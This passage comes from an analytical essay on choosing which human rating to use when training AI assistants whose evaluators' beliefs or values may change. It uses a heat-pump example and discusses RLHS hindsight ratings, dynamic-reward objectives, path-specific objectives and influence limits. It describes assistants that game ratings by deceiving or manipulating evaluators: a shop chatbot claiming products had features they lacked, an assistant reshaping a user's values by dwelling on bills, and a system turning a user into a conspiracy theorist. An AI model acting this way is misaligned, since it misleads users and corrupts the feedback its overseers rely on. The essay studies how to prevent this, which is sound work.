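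3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 + 1.4 = 3.8

If he instead gives her the noise level in decibels and has her picture the holiday that the savings would buy, her weights end up at 7.5 and 2.5, and she says 6.5. She had the same facts both times. Experiments on framing show that presentation can affect judgements, but Velleman's objection would apply even if nobody were trying to mislead her and she made no mistakes.

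Brandt could reply that every fact should be as vivid as possible, but nobody has a scale for comparing the vividness of a sound and a sum of money. Maximum vividness can also distort a judgement. A film of a pump on fire might outweigh everything else she knows, even if such fires are extremely rare.

A better reply is to use whatever representation comes closest to the experience. By that rule, the night-time recording is better than the decibel figure, because she would hear the pump from her bed. The rule is less helpful for savings, which she might experience only as slightly easier months, and it gives no guidance on carbon emissions, whose effects she may never notice. To choose a picture of those effects, the developer has to decide how strongly they ought to move her, which is what he was using the test to find out.

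### Could anyone be fully informed?

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether anyone could know enough to compare whole lives. Gwern's article *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument and divides it by how a person might get that knowledge. Suppose she has to compare a life in a silent village with a life beside a busy road. If she only hears reports, she may not learn what either life is like. If she lives in the village first and remembers it, she can't discover how the road sounds to someone who has never known anything else. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end, but then she might have several conflicting judgements and no reason to think the last one is best.

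Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view of one's possible lives. According to Shemmer, Rosati and Sobel object that no one could have such a view, because experiencing something from one point of view rules out experiencing it from a conflicting one. Rosati also objects that a person might deny that her fully informed self is really her, and so see no reason to follow its advice. She is unsure how strong this objection is, since the informed self might have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense.

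Loeb argues that the informed self would be so different that it is hard to see how its motives could be relevant to the actual person's good. Learning enough might also take many lifetimes. Limiting the information to the science of the person's own day would avoid this, but then what is good for her would depend on what scientists happened to know.

Railton's advice model has a further difficulty. Suppose the informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. She now wants her actual self to convert too, although her actual self has no reason to. Shemmer points out that requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because a benevolent adviser is one who wants to promote the person's well-being, which is what the theory was meant to define. He instead requires that someone whom the actual person reasonably trusts could, at least in principle,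 see why the advice makes sense. He thinks this gives a coherent theory, but one that conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

### Replies from the defenders

Some defenders think Sobel demands too much precision. Gwern describes a reply by Stephen Campbell, who proposes comparing lives in pairs and using points to break ties. The resulting ranking would be accurate without being perfectly precise, like people's comparisons of ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa replies that someone can judge a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. His reply is more convincing for some facts than others. A person can know that chronic pain is terrible without having it, but she may need to hear a hum to know whether she would mind it.

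Another option is to require less information. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends theories based on "informed" preferences rather than "ideal" ones. Ideal preferences require complete information and unlimited mental ability, while people can form informed preferences from accurate information and considered judgements about their options. Informed preferences may be partly inconsistent, and how much information they require can vary with the person and the choice.

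For a heat pump, the noise figures, a realistic estimate of the bills and a few nights near a running unit might be enough. She doesn't need to experience all her possible lives. This is probably the best reply to Sobel, Rosati and Loeb, though someone still has to decide how much information is enough. It doesn't answer Velleman, because even a short list of facts has to be presented somehow.

The defender can also accept that some comparisons have no answer. If some well-informed versions of the evaluator would choose the pump and others would keep her boiler, neither choice may be better for her. The developer can then treat the comparison as undecided, as he would if her preference depended on how the question was framed.

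### Experiences that teach and change a person at once

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that people can't properly evaluate beforehand. Some, such as tasting a durian for the first time, are the only way to learn what something is like. Others change what a person cares about. Having a first child may do both. Paul also imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. The person's vampire friends all say they love it, but their tastes changed when they became vampires.

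Before the experience, the person doesn't know what she is judging. The experience teaches her, but it also changes the standards she judges by. Strohmaier and Messerli raise a similar problem about education in *Preference Change* (2023). If a course of study might change which career someone prefers, it isn't clear which preferences she should use to choose the course.

The heat pump is a mild example, and a diary might be enough to separate learning from value change. Suppose the evaluator predicts that the hum will bother her at 8 out of 10, and then scores it every night. If she records 3 on the first night and 3 on the thirtieth, her prediction was wrong, and she has learned what the hum is like. If she records 8 on the first night and 3 on the thirtieth, she was right about the sound and has since got used to it. Getting used to it can still correct a belief if she had expected never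 to adapt. A diary would help a new parent much less, because the parent's values may start to change as soon as the child is born, before there is a baseline.

Paul herself answers that people can value the discovery itself. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't work out how much she will enjoy it, but she can ask whether she wants to find out what it is like and who she will become.

This is a reasonable way to think about some choices, but discovery alone can't be a sufficient reason to make one. Losing a leg would also teach a person something she could not otherwise learn, but hardly anyone would choose it for that reason. She therefore needs some idea of whether the experience will be good. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks she can get this from people who resemble her. If 70 out of 100 similar people were glad they had made the choice, she can use that figure to estimate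 how likely she is to be glad. Paul worries that a person who relies on such figures is making one of the most personal decisions of her life without consulting her own point of view.

Paul and Pettigrew mainly consider whether to have an experience, but someone comparing two ratings has to judge the experience after it has happened. If the evaluator had wanted to find out what living with a pump was like, that would be a reason to respect her decision to install it, but it wouldn't show that her spring rating was better than her autumn one.

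### Valuing as a kind of believing

Full-information theories also need to explain why information should improve someone's values. The philosopher David Enoch raised this question in 2005, in a passage Gwern quotes. It makes sense to check the batteries in a watch because there is a correct time, and the watch may be wrong about it. If the time were by definition whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to check the batteries. Similarly, if something is good for a person simply because she would want it under certain conditions, it is unclear why those conditions should include full information.

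Enoch's question is easy to answer if valuing something means believing that it is good, because beliefs can be wrong and information can correct them. *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (McCormack, 2023) discusses a version of this view that Alex Gregory defends, in which desires are beliefs about what a person has reason to do.

Suppose the evaluator's neighbour works nights and sleeps during the day. She has always known this, but she is unsure how much his sleep should count when she chooses her heating. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it deserves a weight of 4 and a 0.5 chance that it deserves none, so she gives it:

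0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

After she spends several afternoons with him, her probability that his sleep matters rises to 0.75, and the weight rises to 3. She has learned nothing new about his hours or the pump, so the developer would ordinarily record a value change. If valuing is believing, she has updated a belief about what matters. If she is also right, this is moral learning in the same sense that finding out about the pump's low-noise mode is learning.

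The martingale property would then apply to an evaluator's weights as well as her probabilities. If evaluators could predict that talking to the assistant would make them care less about noise, that would be evidence that they weren't just learning how much noise matters.

The developer could also check whether the assistant presents moral arguments selectively. If it knows ten arguments about whether a neighbour's sleep matters and presents only the two that favour its recommendation, he can show the evaluator the other eight. He has no equivalent of a noise meter for moral questions, but he can look for false premises, ask people with nothing at stake, and check whether her new opinion is consistent with her others. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Logan, who realises that he prefers Shakespeare to Goethe and Melville to Shakespeare, and may therefore come to prefer Melville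 to Goethe. Logan's values can improve this way without any new facts. But consistency is weak evidence of moral truth, because a fanatic's views can also be consistent.

People don't always want what they believe to be good. Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, calls the agent in much philosophical writing "a square", because this agent never does anything on purpose unless he sees something desirable in it. A smoker may believe there is nothing good about her next cigarette and still want it. McCormack argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence, and that a rival view does better. On that view, desire is more like perception, because the thing desired appears good to the person. A stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. Likewise, the evaluator may become convinced that a hum is harmless and still hate it.

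The developer can therefore ask separately how much she minds the noise and how much she thinks it ought to count. If only her first answer changes, he has little reason to call the change moral learning. If her second answer also changes, he should ask for her reasons, since some of them may be claims he can check.

### Lewis's argument against a precise version

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that a precise version of this view conflicts with standard decision theory. In its simplest form, everything is either good, with a value of 1, or not good, with a value of 0, and how much a person desires something equals her probability that it is good.

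Suppose the evaluator doesn't know whether her landlord will install a heat pump, or whether it would be good if he did. She considers four possibilities equally likely:

| | It would be good | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| He installs the pump | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| He does not install it | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Her probability that the pump would be good is 0.5. Half of the cases where he installs it are good, so in Jeffrey's decision theory its desirability is also 0.5, as the view requires.

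A reliable friend now tells her that the landlord will install the pump, or that it would be good if he did, or both. This rules out only the bottom-right possibility. The other three are now equally likely, and two of them are in the "good" column, so her probability that the pump would be good rises to 2/3. But the pump's desirability depends only on the top row, where the two possibilities are still equally likely, so it stays at 0.5 and no longer equals her belief that the pump would be good.

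To see why the problem is general, let A be the installation of the pump and let G be the claim that installing it would be good. If she learns A, the desirability of A stays the same, because it was already an average over the cases where A is true. If desire always equals belief, her probability of G must stay the same too:

P(G) = P(G | A)

This has to hold in every state of belief she might be in. But even if it holds at first, learning "A or G" raises P(G) and leaves P(G | A) unchanged, except in trivial cases such as when she was already certain of A or certain of G.

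Philosophers have found several ways to keep something close to the original view. Huw Price proposed in 1989 that desire matches the probability that something is good given that it happens. In the example, that probability is 0.5 before and after the friend speaks. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek argued in 1997 that Lewis's result depends on using a theory like Jeffrey's, in which an act's value depends on what it is evidence for. They think the view can survive in causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about. In 2004, Hájek and Philip Pettit suggested that the meaning of "it would be good" may depend on the person's state of mind. The claim that has to match her desire would then change when the friend speaks, but Lewis's proof requires it to stay the same.

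Price's reply seems the most useful here because it requires little change. When the developer asks the evaluator how good a pump would be, he can ask her to suppose she has one. Lewis's argument is a strong objection to a particular equation, but it doesn't show that people never learn what is good.

### Judging a change by how it came about

We can ask how a change happened without first settling whether values are beliefs. The visits to the neighbour are a fairly benign case. For a troubling one, suppose training has rewarded the assistant for talking about money because evaluators rated those replies higher. The assistant now brings up heating bills in nearly every reply. She doesn't notice the pattern, and her weights move to 7.5 for savings and 2.5 for quiet.

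Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that human values can change both legitimately and illegitimately, and that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones. She proposes judging a change's legitimacy by how far people determined it themselves.

The talk about bills fails this criterion, since the evaluator neither chose that influence nor knew about it. An assistant would also fail if it learned her weights in the autumn and then showed her only advice that suited them, so that nothing could lead her to reconsider. The visits to the neighbour are less clear, because she chose to visit him but didn't set out to care more about his sleep. If self-determination requires an intention to change, the criterion is too strict, because it rules out much of what people learn from friendship, illness and grief.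 If choosing the activity is enough, it may be too lenient, because people also choose to join groups that then put heavy pressure on their values.

Asking whether she determined the change herself is also somewhat circular, because the answer depends on which of her attitudes count as her own. If months of conversation with the assistant have shaped her ideas about which influences to welcome, then her free choice of influences is partly a result of those conversations.

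Franklin and colleagues consider which preferences people want to have and how they want those preferences to form. They draw on several accounts of manipulation. On one account, an influence is wrong if people can't understand why they have the resulting preference because they were unaware of the process that caused it. On another, an influence is manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. They conclude that people have good reason to want influences that serve their interests, help them towards their own goals and are not manipulative.

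The neighbour case does well by these standards, since the evaluator can explain what changed her mind and consider whether it should have. The talk about bills does badly, because she is unaware of it and its purpose is to raise ratings. But requiring awareness in every case would be too strict. The evaluator who disliked her habit of giving lower ratings to advice under a woman's name has no reason to want the habit back, even if she may never know why it faded.

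An account based on people's own wishes about their preferences could approve of that change, but those wishes can change too. An assistant might first persuade the evaluator that she would like to be less fussy, and then make her less fussy. Appealing to what she would want after calm and informed reflection doesn't avoid this problem. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing calm reflection as the standard already expresses a preference about preferences, and that some people feel their truest wishes emerge when they are emotional. They add that a weak preference about preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

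The developer could also ask whether the evaluator endorses the change, both before and after it happens. The two answers can conflict. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Diana didn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise but was glad afterwards that it had.

| Case | Would she accept the change beforehand? | Does she accept it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the neighbour | Probably | Yes |
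| Constant talk of bills | No | Yes, she thinks she has become sensible |
| Diana's nudge | No | Yes |

If the developer requires both the earlier and the later endorsement, he approves of the visits and rejects the talk of bills, but he also has to reject Diana's nudge and the reform of a contented bigot. If he requires only the later endorsement, he accepts all three, along with any manipulation thorough enough to make its victim grateful.

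Being glad afterwards can be poor evidence even without manipulation. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses parents deciding whether to have their deaf baby's hearing restored. If they decline, they may later be glad, because they will love the person their child has become, and his deafness will be part of his life. Harman argues that they can't use this expected gladness as a reason to decline. The evaluator may similarly become attached to her life with a noisy pump, even though she would have been better off without the pump.

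It helps to ask about the process as well as the result. Before the conversation, the developer can ask her whether she would trust an opinion she reached by spending time with people the pump affects, and whether she would trust one she reached by hearing about money in every reply. She can answer without knowing which opinion she will end up with. Afterwards he can tell her exactly what happened and ask again. If she learns that the assistant kept mentioning bills because this raised its ratings, she may no longer want her new weights.

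This is still too strict if she rejects an unfamiliar influence that would have done her good, and it is partly circular if the assistant has already affected her views about acceptable influence. The developer can reduce the circularity by asking her, before she first uses the assistant, which kinds of influence she accepts, and recording her answers.

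## Choosing which rating a training objective should use

Training requires one number for each reply it uses, however much the developer knows about why the evaluator raised her rating from 5 to 6.5. The developer can use her first rating, her later one or a combination of the two, or leave the reply out of training. Training makes an assistant do more of whatever raises the number, so we can compare these options by working out what an assistant could do to raise the number under each.

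### Waiting for the outcome

When the evaluator rates a recommendation straight after a conversation, she is partly predicting how things will turn out. *RLHS* calls the value she predicts her foresight value, and contrasts it with a hindsight value. Let θ stand for what she cares about, and U(θ) for the total benefit to her of whatever follows, with later benefits counting for less:

foresight value = the average of U(θ) over the outcomes she expects

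hindsight value = the average of U(θ) over the outcomes a world model predicts

The world model is a program that simulates what would happen if she acted on the advice. Developers keep the conversation out of its prompt, so nothing the assistant tells her can affect its predictions.

Suppose the assistant falsely convinces her that the pump has a 50% chance of running quietly, when only 20% of such pumps do. Her immediate rating rises to 6.5. If she sees simulated outcomes before rating, the pump is quiet in a fifth of them, and her ratings average 5, so the assistant gains nothing from the false claim. This holds even if the world model producing the simulations is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

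*RLHS* tested the idea in a simulated shop, where a chatbot could see product features that customers couldn't. A second language model played the customers and supplied the ratings. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for finding a suitable product cheaply. After training on immediate ratings, a small Llama model received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers scored −0.71. In one example, the model claimed that two products had a feature they lacked. After training on hindsight ratings, its average rating was 0.41, but its customers scored 0.18. They still scored 0.12 when the small model served as its own world model.

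The researchers then compared two trained chatbots in a study with 200 people. They gave each participant a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could ask about that feature or the price. They then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

Average satisfaction fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but barely changed for the one trained on hindsight ratings, going from 3.69 to 3.71. The regret rate was 0.64 for the first chatbot and 0.23 for the second. Because the first ratings were almost the same, a developer who looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better.

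This is good evidence that hindsight helps when people have false beliefs about a product, but it isn't evidence about changes in values, because the researchers assigned the participants' requirements. A participant told to find an 8K television couldn't decide halfway through that resolution didn't matter. The definitions also exclude value change, because both use the same θ.

A real evaluator's hindsight rating will use the weights she has by then. Suppose the assistant says nothing false but talks about heating bills until her weights are 7.5 for savings and 2.5 for quiet. Her hindsight ratings will then average 6.5. Waiting for outcomes removes the reward for misleading her about the noise, but the assistant still gets the full 1.5 points for making her mind it less.

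Hindsight ratings can also miss bad advice. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing before their second rating, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good product would not have received a lower rating for it. Outcomes also take time to appear. If each month counts for 5% less than the month before, the first year of a heat pump accounts for just under half of its total value to her. Simulation can cover more years, though *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may be inadequate where consequences unfold in several stages.

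### Whose evaluation counts?

If her values may have changed, someone has to choose which version of her should judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues study this choice with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that acts step by step, using a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward for each step. In the dynamic version, the reward also depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which the system's actions can change.

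Here θ is broader than in *RLHS* and includes beliefs, preferences, emotions and anything else that affects how the evaluator judges a step. θ changes both when she learns about the low-noise mode and when she comes to care less about noise. The model is useful for comparing her earlier and later selves, but it has no separate variables for her new beliefs and her old weights.

Recall Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Each step of exposure to conspiracy theories is worth −100 to him before the change and 100 after it, while each step of being left alone is worth 10 before and −100 after. If the system leaves him alone, he stays as he is. Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the evaluating:

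| Which evaluation counts | Leave Bob alone | Expose him every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

A system that maximises his current evaluations would choose exposure, because it loses 100 on the first step but gains 100 on each later one. Over only two steps, it would leave him alone, since exposure would total 0 and leaving him alone 20. If his final evaluation counts instead, the system would choose exposure even over one step, because 100 is more than 10.

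Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for irreversible changes. If a person would give higher evaluations in the long run after such a change than she ever could without it, a system that maximises current evaluations will bring the change about, provided it plans far enough ahead. Making systems plan less far ahead isn't a full solution, because it can encourage other harmful choices. Clickbait, for example, gets attention immediately and loses trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it even when a far-sighted one might not.

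One argument for adding up Bob's current evaluations is that, if the numbers are right, he has one bad step and two good ones. This assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob and that neither exaggerates. If the first Bob knew how the system used his answers, he could report −1,000 for exposure to prevent it, and the second could then report 1,000 to bring it back.

Counting only Bob's initial evaluation protects him if the developer asks what he wants before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one by then, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it will turn him back into one.

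### Why the numbers can't settle it

Diana, whose AI trainer nudges her off the couch, has the same numbers as Bob. Many people judge the two cases differently because of facts that aren't in the numbers. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the cases alike, so if we are right about both, it gets one wrong.

A developer could add the missing facts to the description or write a special rule for each case. This is easy with two invented people, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that it would work for a system that influences people in very different ways every day, for example by affecting their hobbies, travel plans and politics.

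They compare eight objectives, each of which counts evaluations differently:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Hers at the end | Ignores any objection she had beforehand |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Locks in early values and may make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that |
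| Constrained real-time | Hers at each step, but the system may not change how she develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards tricks like clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | Those of one chosen version of her | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version she could become | Often permits only inaction |

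The last objective accepts a behavior only if every possible version of the person thinks it is at least as good as having no system. It then picks an acceptable behavior that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Bob's two versions disagree so sharply that the system must do nothing.

A less obvious problem with the initial objective is that a system serving someone's early values may still influence those values. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

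All eight objectives either led to influence that Carroll and colleagues considered undesirable or were too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and they judged the results themselves, so the comparison shows how each objective can fail but not how often it would. They think ordinary training on human ratings is close to the final objective, because evaluators judge a reply after reading it. The heat pump evaluator's 6.5 was also given after reading the reply.

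### Later facts, earlier weights

A developer who has measured beliefs and weights separately can also compute a rating from the evaluator's later beliefs and her earlier weights. When she learned about the low-noise mode and also came to care less about noise, this rating was 6.5, compared with the 7.25 she gave.

Others have come close to this idea. Carroll and colleagues mention in passing that a developer could evaluate everything as the person would if her beliefs were correct. The theory in *RLHS* keeps what a person cares about fixed but replaces her predictions with better ones. Neither work tests the idea on people whose values really change.

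Comparing three assistants shows what each option rewards. The first falsely persuades her that the pump has a 0.5 probability of being quiet, when 0.2 is correct. The second raises her probability to 0.5 with fair evidence, and half of such pumps are quiet. The third leaves her correct belief of 0.2 alone and talks about bills until her weights are 7.5 and 2.5. Where a rating depends on the outcome, the table gives the average over many pumps.

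| Rating used for training | False claim | Fair evidence | Talk about bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her first rating | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Her later rating | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Her hindsight rating | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Later beliefs, earlier weights | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Outcomes, earlier weights | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |

Only the last option gives the second assistant a higher score than both of the others, because that assistant recommended a pump that is more likely to be quiet. The score would be the same if it had never explained why. A developer who also wants to reward good explanations needs a separate measure, such as how accurate the evaluator's beliefs are afterwards.

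If no real or simulated outcomes are available, the developer should use the belief that the evidence warrants. This may differ from the belief the evaluator reports, as it did when the assistant showed her only the best two of ten owner reports.

A pair of ratings isn't enough to compute the mixed rating. The developer also needs the evaluator's earlier weights, so he has to ask stipulated-fact questions before the conversation. If he forgets, he can only ask her to remember what she used to care about. He also has to choose which level of her values to hold fixed. In the example where she wanted quiet for sleep and savings for the mortgage, her weights on the pump's features moved to 2.5 and 7.5 because she had updated two beliefs. The mixed rating is 5 if he fixes her weights on the features, which discards what she learned, and 6.5 if he fixes how much she cares about sleep and the mortgage.

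Sometimes she has no earlier weight for the developer to use. She may never have thought about refrigerants before learning that the pump contains one that harms the climate if it leaks. The developer can ask how much this matters to her, but she will be answering after the conversation. He could ask people who haven't spoken to the assistant, or ask her again some weeks later, but neither would give him the weight she would have had at the start.

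The most serious drawback is that earlier weights are sometimes worse. The evaluator discussed earlier lost her habit of marking advice down when it appeared under a woman's name. A mixed rating would keep applying that penalty for as long as the developer used her old weights. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences at the start of treatment. If he approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

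Updating the weights every few months would reduce this problem, but it would also reward an assistant that had already changed someone's values. After his conversion, Bob would tell the developer that he likes conspiracy theories. So the developer should adopt new weights only if he knows how they arose and the process meets his chosen standard of legitimacy.

### Removing credit for influence

The developer can also try to remove the assistant's reason to change her values, without deciding which values are best. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this for "delicate" states, for which it is hard to write a good reward and easy to do harm through deliberate manipulation. The paper suggests a person's political beliefs as an example.

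They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the heat pump, one route runs from the assistant's reply to the evaluator's beliefs and then to her rating, and another runs from the reply to her weights and then to her rating. If the developer treats her weights as delicate, he removes the arrow from the reply to her weights. The assistant then gets credit only for effects that take the other route:

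score of a reply = the rating it would lead to if her weights were what they would have been after a default reply

Suppose the default reply only lists the pump's figures and would have left her weights at 5 and 5. A reply that talks about bills then scores 5, and one that gives fair evidence about noise scores 6.5. A reply that does both also scores 6.5, the same as the mixed rating.

The two methods can differ over a longer period, because this one uses the weights she would have had by now without the assistant's influence, not the ones she started with. If she would have moved to 6 for savings and 4 for quiet over the winter anyway, the score is 6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.5 = 6.8. The score therefore reflects changes in her values that the assistant didn't cause. Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts objective is similar and has the same drawback, which is that the assistant gets no credit for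 helping her think more carefully about what matters.

The developer also has to decide whether the evaluator's beliefs are delicate. If they are, fair evidence about noise scores only 5, and the assistant has no reason to inform her. That may be acceptable when nobody can check the assistant's claims, but it defeats the purpose of most assistants.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system that is optimal for this kind of objective has no incentive to control the delicate state, but it may still change that state by accident. An assistant that mentions heating bills because the information helps people save money could make them care more about money, and that change would not affect its score. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right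 spots but survives clumsy handling.

People's values probably aren't that robust. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides, but they say proving stability is an open problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that the recommender system Farquhar and colleagues simulated doesn't seem stable in this sense.

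Calculating the score is also hard. Nobody can observe an evaluator who hears one reply but has the weights that a different reply would have given her. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't in general identify these effects beyond a single step, so the developer needs a causal model of how her values change. For one conversation, he can estimate her default weights from a random group of similar people who get the default reply. After a year of conversations, he would depend heavily on the causal model.

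### Evaluators the assistant can't reach

Another way to keep the assistant's influence out of the ratings is to collect them from people who never talk to it. The developer could recruit a panel, train a preference model on the panel's ratings, and then leave that model unchanged. Nothing the assistant says to its users would affect the model's scores.

The panel may not want what the evaluator wants, though. Suppose its members give savings a weight of 3 and quiet a weight of 7, and they know that the probability of quiet is 0.5. They rate the recommendation 3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.5 = 5.9. With the same information and her original weights, the evaluator would rate it 6.5.

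A frozen model also preserves the panel's mistakes. If panel members rated pumps with "a low hum" higher, the assistant can learn to use that phrase forever. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how optimising too hard against a learned reward model can raise its scores after they stop tracking what people want. It also argues against fixed targets in general, because both users and society change. On this view, personalisation doesn't avoid the problem if the assistant treats the user's current preferences as the target.

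Frozen evaluators seem more useful for detecting influence than for providing the reward. If users rate the assistant's replies higher and higher while a frozen model gives similar replies the same score, something about the users has probably changed. The change could be good, since users may have learned things the panel never knew. This divergence would give the developer a reason to ask a sample of users the belief and stipulated-fact questions.

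### Leaving ratings out

If a rating fails the checks, the simplest response is to discard it. The developer loses some data but doesn't have to decide which version of the evaluator was right. Unfortunately, the discarded ratings won't be a random sample.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that the researchers repeated in every session and twice within each one. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time.

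Answers were less stable when participants found the comparison difficult, and among people who considered more features of the patients or took longer to decide. So a developer who kept only stable ratings would end up with a higher proportion of easy cases and of quick judgements based on one or two features. Those may be the least useful ratings for teaching an assistant to handle a hard decision.

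The participants also changed for different reasons. Some seemed to use fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to answer more randomly. Keswani and colleagues argue that developers should take account of changes that come from reflection and ignore those from tiredness or inattention. They add that choices alone are a poor guide to which kind of change occurred. Instability is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but not by itself a reason to discard someone's answers.

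Discarding manipulated ratings doesn't remove the reward for manipulation either, unless the checks catch nearly all of them. Suppose an honest reply gets 5, a manipulative one gets 6.5, and the checks catch 60% of the manipulative ones. If the developer discards those, every manipulative reply left in the training data has a score of 6.5. If he replaces them with the 5 that an honest reply would have received, the average for manipulation is:

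0.4 × 6.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 2.6 + 3 = 5.6

This is still more than honesty gets. He would have to give the replies he catches a score of 4 to bring the average down to 5:

0.4 × 6.5 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.6 + 2.4 = 5

A penalty has its own risks. The checks will sometimes fail an honest conversation, for example when many evaluators start with the same mistaken belief about heat pumps. The assistant would then learn to avoid correcting them. It could also learn to manipulate people in ways the checks don't detect. The developer can reduce the second risk by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to monitor the assistant.

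### Limiting how far a system may change someone

A more recent proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), limits the influence itself. It extends the dynamic reward model by giving beliefs and preferences separate variables. It also separates the system's actions from how its designers have it present information and ask for feedback. The system's objective is to improve the person's well-being, subject to several limits.

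Three of these limits apply directly to the heat pump rating. The system must not increase the expected error in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences. It must not move her preferences too far or too fast from where a baseline system would have left them. Her regret when she looks back at the end must not exceed a set amount. The other two limits are that the system should not set her short-term wants against her long-term values, and should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

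The limit on movement is easy to apply once the developer has measured her weights. If talk about bills takes them from 5 and 5 to 7.5 and 2.5, they have moved 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 points. Suppose the baseline would have left them alone and the developer allows 2 points. The conversation breaks the limit, and he doesn't have to decide whether her new weights are better. But the limit would also rule out a good change of 5 points. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences are harmful, as with discrimination or addiction.

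Their formula for movement compares the average preferences under the system with the average under the baseline. Like any check on average weights, it misses opposite changes that cancel out. The developer can avoid this by measuring how far each person moved and then averaging those distances.

The limit on regret uses the preferences she has at the end, which the assistant may have shaped, so the developer would need the limit on movement as well. Kanwal and Tran mostly offer a clear list of things to measure. They report no experiments and leave the baseline, the size of each limit and how to measure preferences for later work.

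### A table for the decision

No single option is best for every rating, and the more thorough ones take more resources. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements on a system should grow with its influence, and the same seems right for ratings. The stakes depend on how much harm bad advice could do and how many people the trained assistant will talk to. They are usually low for a recipe, but high for medical advice or for a small push on people's values that affects millions.

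| What the developer has found | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Two ratings and nothing else | Use the first rating, or a later one if she has seen the outcome | Use neither until she has answered more questions |
| A change no larger than her usual variation | Average the two ratings | Average several blind ratings |
| New beliefs that fair evidence supports, same weights | Use the later rating | Use it, and check a sample against outcomes |
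| New beliefs from false or selective claims, same weights | Use her rating after she sees the full evidence | Use a lower score than an honest reply would get |
| New weights after talking to the assistant, same beliefs | Use the earlier weights | Use the earlier weights, and ask again after some time without the assistant |
| New beliefs and new weights | Combine warranted later beliefs with earlier weights | Combine outcomes with earlier weights |
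| New weights from an influence she accepted in advance and still accepts | Use the later rating | Use it if the new weights last without the assistant |
| A rating that depends on the framing | Use only comparisons that hold under both frames | Do the same, and ask her to explain both ratings |

The first row favours the earlier rating because the assistant has had less opportunity to influence it. This is a weak reason, since the original recommendation may have misled her, and a single later rating given after living with the pump is worth more. The preference for earlier weights is also only a default, which makes sense when the system in training is the most likely cause of the change. It makes much less sense when she changed her mind after a winter with the pump or after visits to her neighbour.

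Few developers could afford to ask every evaluator all these questions, but they could ask a random sample and use the answers to correct the other ratings. If the sample shows that replies that dwell on bills are rated 0.6 points higher than the mixed rating supports, the developer can subtract 0.6 from the ratings of all such replies. Developers should keep drawing new samples during training, because training will push the assistant towards whatever kinds of influence the last correction missed.
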